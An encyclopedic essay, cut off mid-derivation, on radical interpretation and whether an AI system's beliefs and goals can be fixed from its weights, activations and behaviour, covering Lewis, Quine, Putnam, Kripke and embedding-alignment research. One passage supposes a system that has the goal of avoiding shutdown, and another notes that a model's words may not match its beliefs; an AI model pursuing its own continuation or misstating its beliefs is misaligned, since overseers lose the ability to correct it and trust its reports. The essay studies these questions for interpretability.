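# Radical interpretability: whether an AI system's beliefs and goals can be determined from outside

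## The problem of interpreting a system from scratch

Radical interpretation is the problem of working out what a being believes, wants and means from evidence that can be described without assuming any of the three in advance. Philosophers posed it in the 1960s and 1970s about people, such as a speaker whose language no outsider understands. Radical interpretability is the same problem for an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Engineers can record nearly everything that happens inside such a system, but the record consists of unlabeled numbers.

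The phrase "radical interpretability" has no settled definition, but it can be defined as the question of whether, and how far, radical interpretation can succeed for an AI system. The interpreter has to determine the system's beliefs and goals "from outside", meaning that she may open the machine and measure anything in it, but may not rely on anyone's account of what a state means, including the system's own. If the system prints "I believe the bridge is closed", she starts with only a string of characters to explain, because reading it as English, and as sincere, is already interpretation.

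### Karl

The philosopher David Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gave the problem its standard form. He imagines an interpreter who knows everything about a man, Karl, as a physical system, but at first knows nothing about his mind. Lewis calls these physical facts P. They include how Karl moves, what light and sound he absorbs and emits, the masses and charges of his particles, his physical history, and how these things causally depend on one another, so P determines what Karl would have done had something else happened to him first. The task is: "Given P, the facts about Karl as a physical system, solve for the rest."

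The rest has three parts. Ao lists Karl's beliefs and desires in the interpreter's language, Ak lists them in Karl's own, and M gives the meanings of Karl's sentences, chiefly the conditions under which each would be true. Lewis separates Ao from Ak because whether Karl believes that snow is white is a different question from whether he could use "ownsnay isyay itewhay" to express something he believes. Until M is known, answering either question doesn't settle the other.

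Every entry in the two lists has the form "Karl believes (or desires), to degree d, at time t, the proposition that a certain sentence expresses in a certain context." A proposition is the claim a sentence expresses, which can be true or false. Philosophers call belief and desire propositional attitudes because each is directed at a proposition, which they call the attitude's content. The numerical degree of a belief is a credence. The numerical strength of a preference is a utility, and its zero and unit are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale.

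Nobody could carry out this task on a living person, and Lewis did not suggest that anyone try. He uses the all-knowing interpreter only to dramatize his real question, "how do the facts determine these facts?" He presupposes that two Karls exactly alike in P could not differ in what they believe, desire or mean, and he asks which constraints determine these things and how tightly. An AI system also raises the practical question, since someone with limited time and memory may have to find out what the system is aiming at. The facts about the system might completely determine its goals even if no investigator could work out what they are.

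### What the interpreter may look at

Versions of the problem differ mostly in the evidence they allow. Quine's *Word and Object* (1960) allows very little. Its "radical translator" meets a speaker of an entirely unknown language. In the retelling in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, a rabbit runs past, the speaker says "Gavagai", and the translator writes down "Lo, a rabbit" as a guess. Once she has identified the local words for yes and no, she can test the guess by asking "Gavagai?" when another rabbit appears and again when an owl does. The speaker's assents and dissents, and the sensory stimulations that prompt them, are all the evidence she will ever have. This limit follows from Quine's view that the only facts relevant to meaning are facts about how speakers are disposed to behave in observable circumstances. He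 went on to argue that these facts never settle what any individual word refers to.

His student Donald Davidson changed the name to "radical interpretation" and loosened the restrictions on the interpreter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, his interpreter may begin by identifying which sentences the speaker holds true, and sensory stimulation no longer has a special role. Holding a sentence true is already an attitude, so this can seem to assume part of what the interpreter is trying to find out. Davidson replied, as Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas report in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, that one can know that a speaker holds a sentence true without knowing which truth it expresses. A visitor who hears a congregation recite a creed in a foreign language is in roughly this position.

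Davidson also wanted more than a translation manual, because a manual might match sentences in two languages that the reader does not understand. His interpreter has to build a theory that states when each of the speaker's sentences is true, such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". The theory has to derive infinitely many such statements from a finite set of rules.

Lewis's P is far larger, and it includes the inside of Karl's head. *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott's defence of Lewis, adds Karl's evolutionary ancestry and counterfactual histories to the permitted facts, as long as they are described without mental or semantic terms. Elliott also warns against taking the 1974 paper for Lewis's whole theory. The paper's principles for ascribing beliefs and desires draw on Karl's behaviour and his history of evidence, and make little use of his inner workings. Lewis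 later judged the paper "too behaviouristic". His considered view identified beliefs and desires with inner physical states, picked out by their typical causes and effects.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a version of this problem for machines called computational interpretation. The task is to determine a system's propositional attitudes from the algorithm it runs, its computational states, and the relevant facts about its environment. This leaves out the physical details of the hardware, on the assumption that they make no further difference to the attitudes once the computation and environment are fixed. A philosopher who holds that belief requires a conscious mind, and that consciousness requires the right biological material, would reject this assumption. Chalmers also allows the interpreter to look for "generalized" attitudes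 instead, such as models and goals, which do not obviously require a mind. In this weaker sense, even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of reaching 70.

For a neural network, Chalmers's computational facts are its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history. These terms need explaining. A neural network is a large piece of arithmetic, built from simple units in successive layers. Each unit takes the numbers that the previous layer produced, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, and puts the total through a fixed simple function. The number that comes out is the unit's activation, and it feeds the next layer. For a whole layer with input x this is

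a = f(Wx + b)

where W is a table of weights, b is a list of constants (usually counted among the weights), and f might be the rule that replaces every negative number with zero. Current systems combine such layers with more elaborate ones, but the distinction between weights and activations carries over. Activations change with every input, whereas weights normally stay fixed once training has ended.

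Training sets the weights. A program starts them at random values, runs the network on an example, measures the error in its output, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. A language model is a network that takes in text and gives a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Its developers first train it on a vast quantity of human writing, then usually train it further to answer questions and carry out instructions. Programmers never enter a list of beliefs, so if the model has any, training produced them. Chalmers suggests looking in the weights for standing beliefs, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, and in the activations for judgements the system is making at the moment.

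### Belief, meaning and charity

Suppose a woman points at a jackdaw on the lawn and says "There's a magpie." She may think the bird is a magpie, or she may recognize it as a jackdaw and use "magpie" as her word for jackdaws. Her remark depends on both what she believes and what her words mean, so the remark alone doesn't reveal either. An interpreter who knew one could work out the other, but the radical interpreter knows neither. Davidson's *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) concludes that a theory of interpretation must assign meanings to the utterances and beliefs to the speaker at the same time. He compares this problem to one in decision theory, where a choice depends on both how likely the chooser thinks the outcomes are and how much she wants them.

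Collecting more remarks does not solve this problem. An interpreter could take "magpie" to mean teapot and still account for everything the woman says or assents to, as long as he also assumes she believes that teapots hop about on lawns. The objection to this interpretation is that such a belief would be absurd.

The principle of charity turns this objection into a rule. An interpreter should prefer readings on which the subject is largely rational and right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ideas in Davidson's use of the principle. The subject's beliefs should cohere, and in the most basic cases, such as perception, a belief should be about whatever in the world causes it. "Right" here can only mean right in the interpreter's own opinion. That sounds arrogant, but Lewis replies, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?"

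He does think that crude agreement asks for the wrong thing. A man whose only clock runs ten minutes slow ought to be wrong about the time, and a good interpretation gives him the error. So Lewis proposes that Karl and his interpreters should share a method of learning, and not necessarily its results. There should be a single inductive method I and a single set of basic values V such that, approximately,

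I(our evidence) = our beliefs, and I(Karl's evidence) = Karl's beliefs;

V(our beliefs) = our desires, and V(Karl's beliefs) = Karl's desires.

The word "approximately" matters because upbringing can change the method and the values themselves. For example, Karl may or may not have learned to distrust hasty generalization or to like raw eel.

Lewis adds five principles. Karl's attitudes should give him good reasons for what he does, so that his actual behaviour is the option with the highest expected utility by his own credences and utilities (Rationalization). They should include the attitudes of someone who takes part in a convention of truthful speech, such as wanting not to shout "Ionlay!" unless a lion is present (Truthfulness). The meanings of his sentences must follow from finitely many rules (Generativity), and his beliefs must be the same whether expressed in his language or ours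 (the Triangle Principle). What Karl is disposed to say should normally express what he believes, unless he has a special reason to deceive or be secretive (Manifestation).

Lewis disputes Davidson's order of work. Davidson's interpreter starts from the sentences that Karl holds true and solves for belief and meaning together. Lewis suspects that this smaller problem is severely indeterminate, even if the full one has a fairly definite answer, because it leaves out everything Karl does besides talk. He would first work out Karl's attitudes from all of his behaviour, treating speech as just more behaviour, and then work out what his sentences mean. If Lewis is right, only an interpreter who has little except sentences to go on has to solve for belief and meaning together. Someone who studies a language model through its text alone is in much the same position. If the model also plays games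 or operates software, she has some non-verbal behaviour to work with, and the internals of any model give her another kind of non-verbal evidence.

### An AI system compared with Karl

An AI system is in several respects easier to interpret than a human. Chalmers observes that nobody has the full knowledge of a human brain that Lewis's scenario requires, whereas researchers can have near-full knowledge of the algorithmic facts about an AI system. They can save every activation, rerun the same input from the same starting state, or change one word of the input and compare the results. They can also intervene by changing an internal state and observing what changes downstream, then restore the original state.

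Repeatable runs matter because, as Elliott stresses, attitudes consist partly in dispositions that may never show themselves. Karl might fear clowns, in that he would run from one, even if he never meets one. An interpreter of the real Karl would have to guess at this. With a network, she can test for such a disposition by presenting the relevant situation many times, with small variations, and erasing every trace of each run before the next.

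However, outsiders often cannot obtain the weights of a commercial model. The computer also does not store the environment, which Chalmers counts among the relevant facts. He also notes that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever halt. If an attitude depended on a fact of that sort, a complete listing of the program would not be enough to determine whether the system had that attitude.

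A machine is harder to interpret than a human where interpretation depends on charity. Lewis's assumption that Karl and his interpreters share a method I and values V is plausible because they are all human beings with human bodies and childhoods. A language model has neither. Its life history of evidence is largely text, and there is no obvious reason to expect that training gave it human habits of inference or human tastes. Charity tells the interpreter to ask what she would have believed in the subject's place, but it is unclear what a model's place would be.

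Training on human text also makes a system's statements, the most convenient evidence, less reliable. People write "I'm exhausted" and "I'd love to help", so a system trained to continue human writing will produce such sentences in suitable contexts whether or not it has any corresponding state. Plain statements of fact raise the same doubt. A model could write "Paris is the capital of France" because some state in it represents that fact, or because some state tracks what people usually write after "the capital of France". These two possibilities would lead to different outputs where people commonly write something false. Karl's interpreter may take his words at face value unless he has a motive to deceive, but a model's words could differ from its beliefs without any motive. Its words are still evidence, like everything else it does, but its interpreter cannot assume Manifestation by default,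 as Karl's can.

In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis says he had stated the problem too individualistically, and that the interpreter should first interpret Karl's kind. His example is a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A certain hardware state counts as having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state does in 58Cs generally. A defective 58C in the same state also has that number in register 17, even though the state does something else in that machine. Likewise, Karl might believe himself a fool because he is in the state that plays the role of that belief in most human beings, even though it doesn't play that role in him.

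Unlike separately trained models, copies of one language model resemble the calculators, since they share every weight. Each separately trained model starts from its own random values, so a unit in one may have no equivalent at the same position in another, and the relevant kind may contain only a single set of weights. Lewis allows for something similar in a footnote, where he says that if people turned out to differ vastly in hardware, Karl's kind might contain only Karl and his merely possible counterparts. An interpreter of AI systems may have to start over with each new model or show that what she learned about the last one also applies to the new one.

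### Two ways for an interpretation to be left open

Underdetermination means that the available evidence fits several interpretations, though one of them may still be correct. Suppose a neighbour leaves home on a dry morning with an umbrella. She may expect rain, or she may be returning the umbrella to a friend. What an onlooker has seen fits both explanations, but her diary might show which is correct.

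Suppose a surveyor has measured the position of every stone on a hill, and someone asks where the hill ends and the plain begins. He could draw the line at one contour or at another slightly lower. Both fit all the facts about the ground, so further measurement wouldn't help him choose. Indeterminacy means that several interpretations are equally correct even given all the facts.

Whether an interpreter lacks evidence or there is no correct interpretation to find depends on what she counts as all the facts. Two readings of a speaker could both agree with everything he would ever say or do, though only one matches the way his brain produces the behaviour. For Quine, behaviour exhausts the relevant facts, so there is no truth about which reading is correct. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, he claimed that there is no determinate meaning to discover, not that meanings are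 hard to discover. Lewis can say that the evidence was merely incomplete, and look inside the head. A proof that an AI system's behaviour fits several sets of goals therefore does not show that the system has no definite goals, unless one adds a view like Quine's, or the interpretationist view that a system has whatever attitudes best explain its behaviour.

Lewis expects some indeterminacy. He concedes that the truth conditions of whole sentences do not fix the meanings of the words inside them, and that where no interpretation satisfies every principle, different compromises may be equally good. He mentions the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible case. But he refuses to accept that two interpretations could both satisfy every principle perfectly and still differ on what Karl believes or wants. If someone proved to him that the known constraints permitted this, he would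 conclude that some constraint was still missing. He calls this a credo, and he offers no argument that the missing constraint must exist. The credo is also easier to hold about people than about neural networks, because Lewis draws his constraints from what everybody already takes for granted about persons, and there is no comparable common knowledge about neural networks.

In the 1983 postscripts, Lewis considers what to say about Karl when the best schemes of interpretation tie and assign him conflicting attitudes. He allows crediting Karl either with only the attitudes that all the tied schemes assign or, "more daringly", with every attitude that any of them assigns. The choice could have practical consequences for an AI system. If only one of two equally good interpretations gives the system the goal of avoiding shutdown, the system can be credited with that goal under the daring option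 but not the cautious one.

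## Whether use and structure fix what a symbol refers to

A name refers to a thing, and a predicate such as "is a rabbit" applies to some things and not to others. Quine, Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke each argued that knowing when each of a speaker's sentences is true is not enough to work out what the individual words refer to. Haukioja (2017) counts these as the three central arguments in analytic philosophy that involve indeterminate reference. Much of an interpreter's evidence about a machine concerns how it uses its symbols and how its internal states relate to one another. If the arguments succeed, the interpreter could know all of this and still be unable to say whether a symbol refers to Rome or to Paris.

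### Rabbits and rabbit parts

Quine's translator finds that speakers assent to "Gavagai" when a rabbit is in view and dissent when there is only an owl. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a second translator, who suspects that these speakers do not think in terms of whole animals and translates "Gavagai" as "Lo, an undetached rabbit part". Whenever a rabbit is in view, so is an undetached part of it, so no assent or dissent could be evidence against this translation. "Lo, a brief stage in the life of a rabbit" would fit the speakers' responses equally well.

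The first translator might point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A yes seems to favour whole rabbits, since an ear is not a foot. But to ask the question she must already have translated the local expression for "is the same as". If that expression means "is part of the same rabbit as", the speaker should say yes on her colleague's reading too. Philosophers dispute whether this kind of reinterpretation always works. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to strengthen the first translator's objection, while Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard hold that a translator can always compensate with another odd translation elsewhere.

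Quine's argument then runs:

1. The only facts about what words mean are facts about when speakers are disposed to assent and dissent.
2. Those dispositions fit a translation on which "gavagai" applies to rabbits. With adjustments elsewhere, they also fit one on which it applies to undetached rabbit parts.
3. So there is no fact as to which of these "gavagai" applies to.

Someone who rejects the first premise can accept the second and conclude only that behaviour does not settle what a symbol refers to. Nimtz (2005) stresses that Quine's stronger conclusion has nothing to do with words being vague. Quine later regretted calling it "inscrutability of reference", which suggests a hidden fact, and thought "indeterminacy" would have been clearer.

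The rabbit example depends on rabbits and their parts always turning up together. In a later essay, *Ontological Relativity* (1968), Quine used a method that doesn't require this, based on proxy functions. A proxy function is a rule that assigns each object a proxy, with no two objects sharing one. The translator takes each name to refer to the proxy of its usual bearer, and each predicate to apply to the proxies of the things it usually applies to. In the encyclopedia's account, Davidson's example pairs each place with the area 100 miles to its south. "Rome" then refers to the area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" applies to every area 100 miles south of an Italian city. The sentence "Rome is a city in Italy" is still true if and only if Rome is a city in Italy.

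### The permutation argument on three cities

Putnam used this idea to argue against a whole picture of how language relates to the world. His argument uses a permutation, which is a proxy function that shuffles a set of objects among themselves. For example, suppose the domain of a tiny language, the set of things it can be about, contains Rome, Milan and Paris. The language has two names, "Rome" and "Paris", one predicate, "is Italian", and logical words such as "not", "and" and "everything".

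Let the permutation π send Rome to Paris, Paris to Milan, and Milan to Rome. Applying it to the standard reading gives a rival one:

| Expression | Standard reading | Permuted reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Rome" | Rome | Paris |
| "Paris" | Paris | Milan |
| "is Italian" | applies to Rome and Milan | applies to Paris and Rome |

"Rome is Italian" is true on the standard reading because "Italian" applies to Rome. On the permuted reading, "Rome" refers to Paris and "Italian" applies to Paris, so the sentence is still true. "Paris is Italian" is false on the standard reading. On the permuted reading, "Paris" refers to Milan and "Italian" does not apply to Milan, so the sentence is still false.

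The same holds for every other sentence. If I is the standard reading and I* the permuted one, then for any name n and predicate F,

I*(n) = π(I(n)), and I*(F) = the set of all π(x) for x in I(F).

Because π never sends two objects to the same place, π(I(n)) belongs to I*(F) exactly when I(n) belongs to I(F). Every simple sentence therefore keeps its truth value. So do sentences built with "not", "and" and "or", because their truth values depend only on those of their parts. "Everything is Italian", "something is not Italian" and "exactly two things are Italian" depend on how many objects the predicate applies to, and shuffling the objects does not change the number. "Rome is Paris" stays false because π sends different cities to different places. If the language also had a word for a relation, such as "is north of", we would apply π to both cities in each pair that the word applies to.

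*The Price of Inscrutability* separates the argument into a philosophical premise and a technical one. The philosophical premise is that whatever gives a language its meaning constrains what words refer to only through the meanings of whole sentences. The technical premise is that many different assignments of reference yield the right results for whole sentences. Together, they imply that what the words refer to is indeterminate. The technical premise can be proved, and the example of the three cities is a proof of a small case. An opponent of the conclusion therefore has to find something that constrains the reference of words directly.

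She might first hope that evidence about other possible circumstances would help. The permuted predicate applies to Paris and Rome, the only two national capitals in this domain, so the rival reading could take "is Italian" to mean "is a national capital". This reading gets every truth value right as things stand. But if France had moved its capital to Lyon, "Rome is Italian" would be false on the rival reading and still true on the standard one. A speaker who still asserted the sentence in that case would show that the rival reading was wrong.

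A more complicated reading of "is Italian" avoids this test. On this reading, the predicate applies, in any circumstances, to the π-image of whatever would be Italian in those circumstances. The two readings now agree in every possible situation, including any an experimenter could arrange, so changing a system's inputs and recording which sentences it accepts can't rule out this version.

### Putnam's conclusion and Lewis's

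Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, reconstructs the larger argument with an example. A detective says that Jack the Ripper did this, that and the other, and so gives the name "Jack the Ripper" to whoever did those things. This works because the rest of the detective's vocabulary already refers to something. Lewis then considers the view that all words get their reference in this way at once, so that the correct interpretation of a language is whichever one makes the speakers' total theory true. On this view, which he calls global descriptivism, there is no vocabulary whose reference is already settled.

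A consistent theory is one that some possible arrangement of objects would make true. If the actual world contains enough objects, we can reproduce that arrangement by choosing which objects the names refer to and which objects each predicate applies to. Almost any world therefore makes almost any consistent theory true on some interpretation, and global descriptivism counts that interpretation as correct. So a consistent theory can hardly be false unless it is wrong about how many things there are. Lewis remarks that the mathematics is trivial and that M. H. A. Newman anticipated the argument in 1928.

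Putnam used the result against metaphysical realism, the view that even a theory ideal by every human standard could be false. PhilPapers' *The Model Theoretic Argument* notes that he did not accept radical indeterminacy himself, but thought that realists were committed to it. Lewis thought it obvious that a consistent theory can be false, so he took the argument to refute global descriptivism and concluded that something besides the truth of our theories must constrain reference.

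Newman's point also applies to structure inside a machine. Suppose someone finds that a network's states stand in a certain pattern of relations and claims that this pattern matches one in the world. If any relations among any objects can count as the match, that person has claimed little more than that the world contains enough objects.

### Plus and quus

Kripke's argument concerns rules. Suppose a student has only ever added numbers below 57. Kripke defines another operation, quus:

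x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57; otherwise x quus y = 5.

Her past answers are correct for both addition and quaddition. The two operations differ only on problems she has not yet done, such as 68 and 57, where addition gives 125 and quaddition gives 5. Kripke asks what makes it true that she meant addition by "plus" all along.

Her finite list of past answers can't settle whether she meant addition or quaddition. Nor can any instruction she gave herself, since an instruction consists of more symbols, and a perverse interpreter can read those as telling her to quadd. A disposition to say "125" can't settle it either, because, as Lewis points out in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), she may have had no such disposition. Faced with large enough numbers, she might put her homework aside and complain that it was too hard, even though she had meant addition the whole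 time. People also make systematic mistakes, and someone who is disposed to forget to carry a digit can still mean addition.

Entering 68 and 57 into a neural network doesn't solve the problem, because the interpreter still has to decide what to make of the answer. Suppose a network gives correct sums for numbers of up to three digits and wrong ones for numbers of ten digits. She could say that it adds but makes mistakes with large numbers, or that it computes some other function without error. Both descriptions fit all the outputs, and running more sums only adds outputs that both can be made to fit. To call an output a mistake, she needs a standard that comes from something other than the outputs.

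### Causes and "just more theory"

The most obvious way to rule out the permuted reading of "Rome" is to look at what causes people to use the name. They use it because they have dealt with Rome, or with other people who have, and these causal chains do not lead back to Paris. According to a causal theory of reference, a name refers to whatever is at the start of the right sort of causal chain.

Putnam replies that this is "just more theory". Stating the constraint requires words such as "causes" and "refers", which belong to the same language as "Rome", so the permutation can shuffle what they apply to as well. The sentence "Our uses of the name 'Rome' go back causally to Rome" is then true on the permuted reading, because "go back causally to" applies to a shuffled set of pairs.

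Lewis answers that Putnam has mistaken what the constraint requires. An interpretation must pair names with things that actually stand in the causal relation, not just make the sentences of a causal theory true. In the same way, a bridge stays up because its steel is strong, whatever anyone takes the sentence "the steel is strong" to mean. Lewis grants, following Michael Devitt, that the sceptic can always win the debate by asking what the words of the latest answer refer to. But the answer may still be correct, and its words may refer to the right things because of the constraint it describes.

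This exchange affects whether an interpreter of machines can take for granted what her own words refer to, since she uses them to describe what causes a network's states. If her word "Rome" refers to Rome, she can test whether images of Rome or of Paris activate a certain state. If Putnam's reply succeeds, her words are as indeterminate as the network's, and the problem is not unique to machines.

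Even if Lewis is right, causes leave much of what a symbol refers to unsettled. A rabbit and its undetached parts reflect the same light into the same eyes. A causal chain also has many links. A camera image of Rome depends on the city, the light and the pattern of pixels, and a state might refer to any of these. Lewis discusses a brain in a vat that a computer has always fed with false experiences. On a causal theory, its word "Vienna" refers to the part of the program that prompts the word, because the brain has never had contact with the city. A language model is less isolated because people who had dealt with Vienna wrote some of its training text, so what its symbols refer to may depend partly on its training history.

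Lewis does not rely on causes to answer Putnam. He thinks causal links matter mainly because speakers think of a thing as whatever they are causally acquainted with in a certain way. That makes the causal link part of a description, and Lewis accepts that this kind of causal theory is just more theory.

### More and less natural meanings

Lewis instead places the missing constraint in the things that words refer to. Most sets of objects are arbitrary, but some, such as the set of all silver things, contain objects that are really alike. He calls the properties that define such sets "natural" and proposes that they are more eligible than others to be what words mean. He credits the idea to G. H. Merrill, who was not a realist but had recommended it to realists.

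Naturalness comes in degrees. Lewis expects physics to discover the perfectly natural properties, such as mass and charge. Any other property is less natural the longer the chain of definitions needed to reach it from these. Being a cat takes a long chain to define, but belonging to an arbitrary collection of objects takes a much longer one. Individual things also vary in naturalness. Lewis compares a cat called Bruce with the cat-shaped chunk of matter that is always a few steps behind him. The kind and density of matter change abruptly at Bruce's boundary, but not at the chunk's.

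A correct interpretation has to balance eligibility against making the speaker's theory true. It may assign an unnatural meaning with good reason. For example, philosophers talk about "grue", a property that on one common definition belongs to green things before a certain date and to blue things after it. Lewis admits that how to weigh the two considerations is vague, and expects some moderate indeterminacy to remain.

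On this proposal, the contrived version of the permuted "is Italian" is much less eligible than the "national capital" version, because its definition must include both the definition of "is Italian" and the permutation. In a language with one predicate and three objects, it is easy to find a permutation that happens to produce a natural predicate. With thousands of predicates, a natural rival is much less likely, because a single permutation would have to turn every predicate into something fairly natural. Eligibility therefore does more to settle the meanings of a rich set of symbols than of a few isolated ones.

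Lewis applies the same idea to Kripke's puzzle. Quaddition is "worse by a disjunction" because its definition joins two different procedures with an "otherwise", so addition is the default interpretation. The student could still intend to quadd, but only if something about her favoured that interpretation, such as having told herself that it would be fun to tease philosophers. In a network, a separate mechanism that switched the output to 5 for large numbers might favour quaddition in the same way.

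The gavagai case is harder to settle by appeal to naturalness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Lewis's view as favouring rabbits over undetached rabbit parts, but Lewis himself is more doubtful. He writes in a footnote that the parts "seem only a little, if any, less eligible than rabbits themselves". Naturalness therefore helps most in ruling out wildly gerrymandered readings, and much less when each rival reading divides up the world sensibly.

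Some critics complain that philosophers should interpret thoughts before words. Lewis agrees, but shows in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* that the same trouble arises for thoughts. A man might receive exactly the same evidence and behave in the same way in two possible worlds, although the things he never observes are ordinary in one and horrible in the other. An interpreter can swap the credences and values she ascribes to him for these two worlds without changing any prediction about what he does. By repeating such swaps, she can reinterpret a reasonable man as one who expects, or even wants, the unseen part of the world to be horrible. Charity rules this out, but Lewis thinks charity has to favour natural contents. Otherwise it would give her no reason to ascribe a desire for long life rather than a desire for long life unless one was born on a Monday.

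Lewis says that being natural is part of what it is for something to be the content of a thought. He does not present the preference for natural contents as a discovery about human psychology. No experiment on a network could therefore confirm the principle, because an interpreter needs it before she can say what any of the network's states are about. Putnam called talk of elite properties "spooky", and one may suspect that Lewis adopted it because it gives the answers he wanted. Lewis's defence is that physics already claims to find out which properties are basic. But nobody can write out the definitions that lead from physics to "is Italian", let alone compare their lengths. The principle also favours what is natural by the standard of physics, which may not be what is familiar to people. A regularity in images that a network responds to could be highly eligible as content even if no language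 has a word for it.

### Davidson's temperature scales

Davidson accepted that rival assignments of reference are equally good, and thought this harmless. Water freezes at 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius, but its freezing point is not indeterminate, because the two numbers record the same fact on different scales. He held that different schemes of reference likewise record the same facts about what a speaker means, as long as the interpreter keeps to one scheme. In the three-city language, an interpreter who took "Rome" from the permuted reading and "is Italian" from the standard one would wrongly conclude that "Rome is Italian" is false.

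The comparison with temperature scales depends on what stays the same. A formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit (F = 1.8C + 32), and both scales rank objects in the same order from colder to hotter. Permuting what words refer to preserves every sentence's truth value and all logical relations between sentences, but not the link between "Rome" and Rome. Davidson can accept this because he thinks interpreting someone depends only on sentences and their truth conditions. On his view, the question of whether a machine's internal symbol refers to Rome has an answer only relative to a scheme of reference.

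Davidson extended the comparison to a case that fits it less well. When someone calls emeralds "blue", an interpreter can suppose either that she uses the word differently or that she is mistaken, as with the woman on the lawn who called a jackdaw a magpie. Davidson held that no fact settles which is right in this case either. But this choice changes whether the speaker has made a mistake, whereas switching to Celsius never changes which object is hotter, so someone who wants to know whether a system has false beliefs can't treat the choice as a matter of convenience.

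Other philosophers doubt that Davidson's use of permutations is justified. Jackman, in *Radical Interpretation and the Permutation Principle*, objects to the assumption that permuting a satisfactory theory of truth always yields another satisfactory one. A theory of truth is part of a larger theory of the speaker's behaviour, which may not remain satisfactory after the permutation. Williams, in *Permutations and Foster Problems*, argues that the principle Davidson needs would bring back an old problem. A theory may state that "Snow is white" is true if and only if grass is green. This is correct, since snow is white and grass is green, but it doesn't give the meaning of the sentence. A principle that allows permuted theories of reference may also allow theories like this one.

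### Matching one network with another

An engineer might hope to avoid these disputes by comparing networks. Many networks turn each text or image into an embedding, a long list of numbers that one can treat as a point in a high-dimensional space. Items the network treats as similar usually lie close together. If separately trained networks arrange the same items in the same pattern, it is natural to think that the pattern comes from the world.

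*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposed that as networks improve, their embeddings converge on a shared model of reality. To measure agreement, the researchers took each item's nearest neighbours in one network and counted how many were also its nearest neighbours in another. Among 78 vision models, those that performed better on a range of tasks agreed more with one another. Better language models also agreed more with vision models when the researchers compared captions with pictures. This agreement was still low, at about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the paper left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

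The three cities show how embeddings can be matched without a dictionary. By air, Rome is about 480 km from Milan and 1,100 km from Paris, and Milan is about 640 km from Paris. Suppose two networks each have three unlabeled points whose distances are in these proportions. Only one way of pairing the points preserves these proportions. If the cities were equally far apart, all six pairings would preserve them, so matching depends on the pattern being irregular.

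Jha, Zhang and colleagues carried out a much larger version in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025). Their method, vec2vec, learns to translate text embeddings from one model's space into another's without any examples of text that both models have embedded. They trained it to produce translations that a second network could not distinguish from genuine embeddings, to return roughly to the starting point when translating there and back, and to preserve the distances between items. In the best cases, the translated embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the correct ones, where 1 means they point in the same direction. For some pairs of models, the method matched more than 8,000 shuffled embeddings without an error. The researchers also recovered information about the original documents from translated embeddings, so the method is a security risk for companies that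 store embeddings and assume nobody else can read them.

This is strong evidence that some pairs of models share enough structure for a researcher to pair the symbols of one with those of the other. But the pairing alone doesn't determine what either model's symbols refer to. Let m be the rule that pairs each state of network A with a state of network B, and let I be a reading that says what each state of B refers to. Then I(m(a)) is a reading of each state a in A. If π permutes the things referred to, π(I(m(a))) is also a reading, and it agrees just as well with B when the reading of B is permuted in the same way. The two networks match whether the paired states refer to Rome or to Paris. An interpreter who already understands B can use the pairing to read A. If she doesn't understand B, she has only the kind of translation manual that Davidson found insufficient, one that matches sentences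 in two languages she doesn't understand. Text models also learn from similar bodies of human writing, so their agreement might come from how people write as well as from what they write about.

The interpreter could instead compare the network's points directly with a map. On the permuted reading, the points that stood for Rome and Milan stand for Paris and Rome, respectively. If distance between points represents distance on the ground, the network's three distances are all wrong on this reading, which counts against it under the principle of charity. The interpreter could keep the reading by claiming that the points represent a shuffled relation on which Paris and Rome are 480 km apart. Lewis's principle would rule out that relation because it is less natural than distance.

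So structure can rule out a permutation once the interpreter has limited which relations it may represent. But more than one fairly natural relation can still fit. The spacing of the points might represent how far apart the cities are, how long it takes to travel between them, or how rarely people mention them together. Those relations could produce much the same pattern, and a network that learned only from text might plausibly be tracking any of them.

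## Beliefs and goals inferred from choices

Lewis proposed to work out Karl's beliefs and desires from everything Karl does, and to interpret his speech afterwards. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, seems to offer a method. It describes an agent who has a credence p(s) in each possible state of the world s and a utility u for each outcome, and who picks the option with the highest expected utility:

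EU(option) = the sum, over all states s, of p(s) × u(what the option yields in s).

The interpreter has to work through this formula backwards. She knows which options the agent picks, and she wants to find p and u.

### From preferences to credences

A representation theorem shows that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, some credences and utilities would produce exactly those preferences through the formula above. One typical condition is that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Another is that when two bets pay the same if it snows, the agent's preference between them depends only on what they pay if it doesn't.

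Frank Ramsey sketched the first such theorem in 1926. Suppose a woman prefers a bicycle to a kettle. Ramsey first looks for a proposition that she doesn't care about in itself and thinks is as likely to be true as false. A coin's landing heads will do if she is indifferent between "bicycle if heads, kettle if tails" and "kettle if heads, bicycle if tails". Let the kettle have utility 0 and the bicycle 1. A radio has utility 0.5 if she is indifferent between getting it and tossing the coin for the bicycle or the kettle. A lamp has utility 0.25 if she is indifferent between getting it and tossing the coin for the radio or the kettle.

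These utilities can then measure her other credences. Suppose she is indifferent between the lamp and a bet that gives her the bicycle if the ferry is late and the kettle if it is on time. If c is her credence that the ferry will be late, then

c × 1 + (1 − c) × 0 = 0.25,

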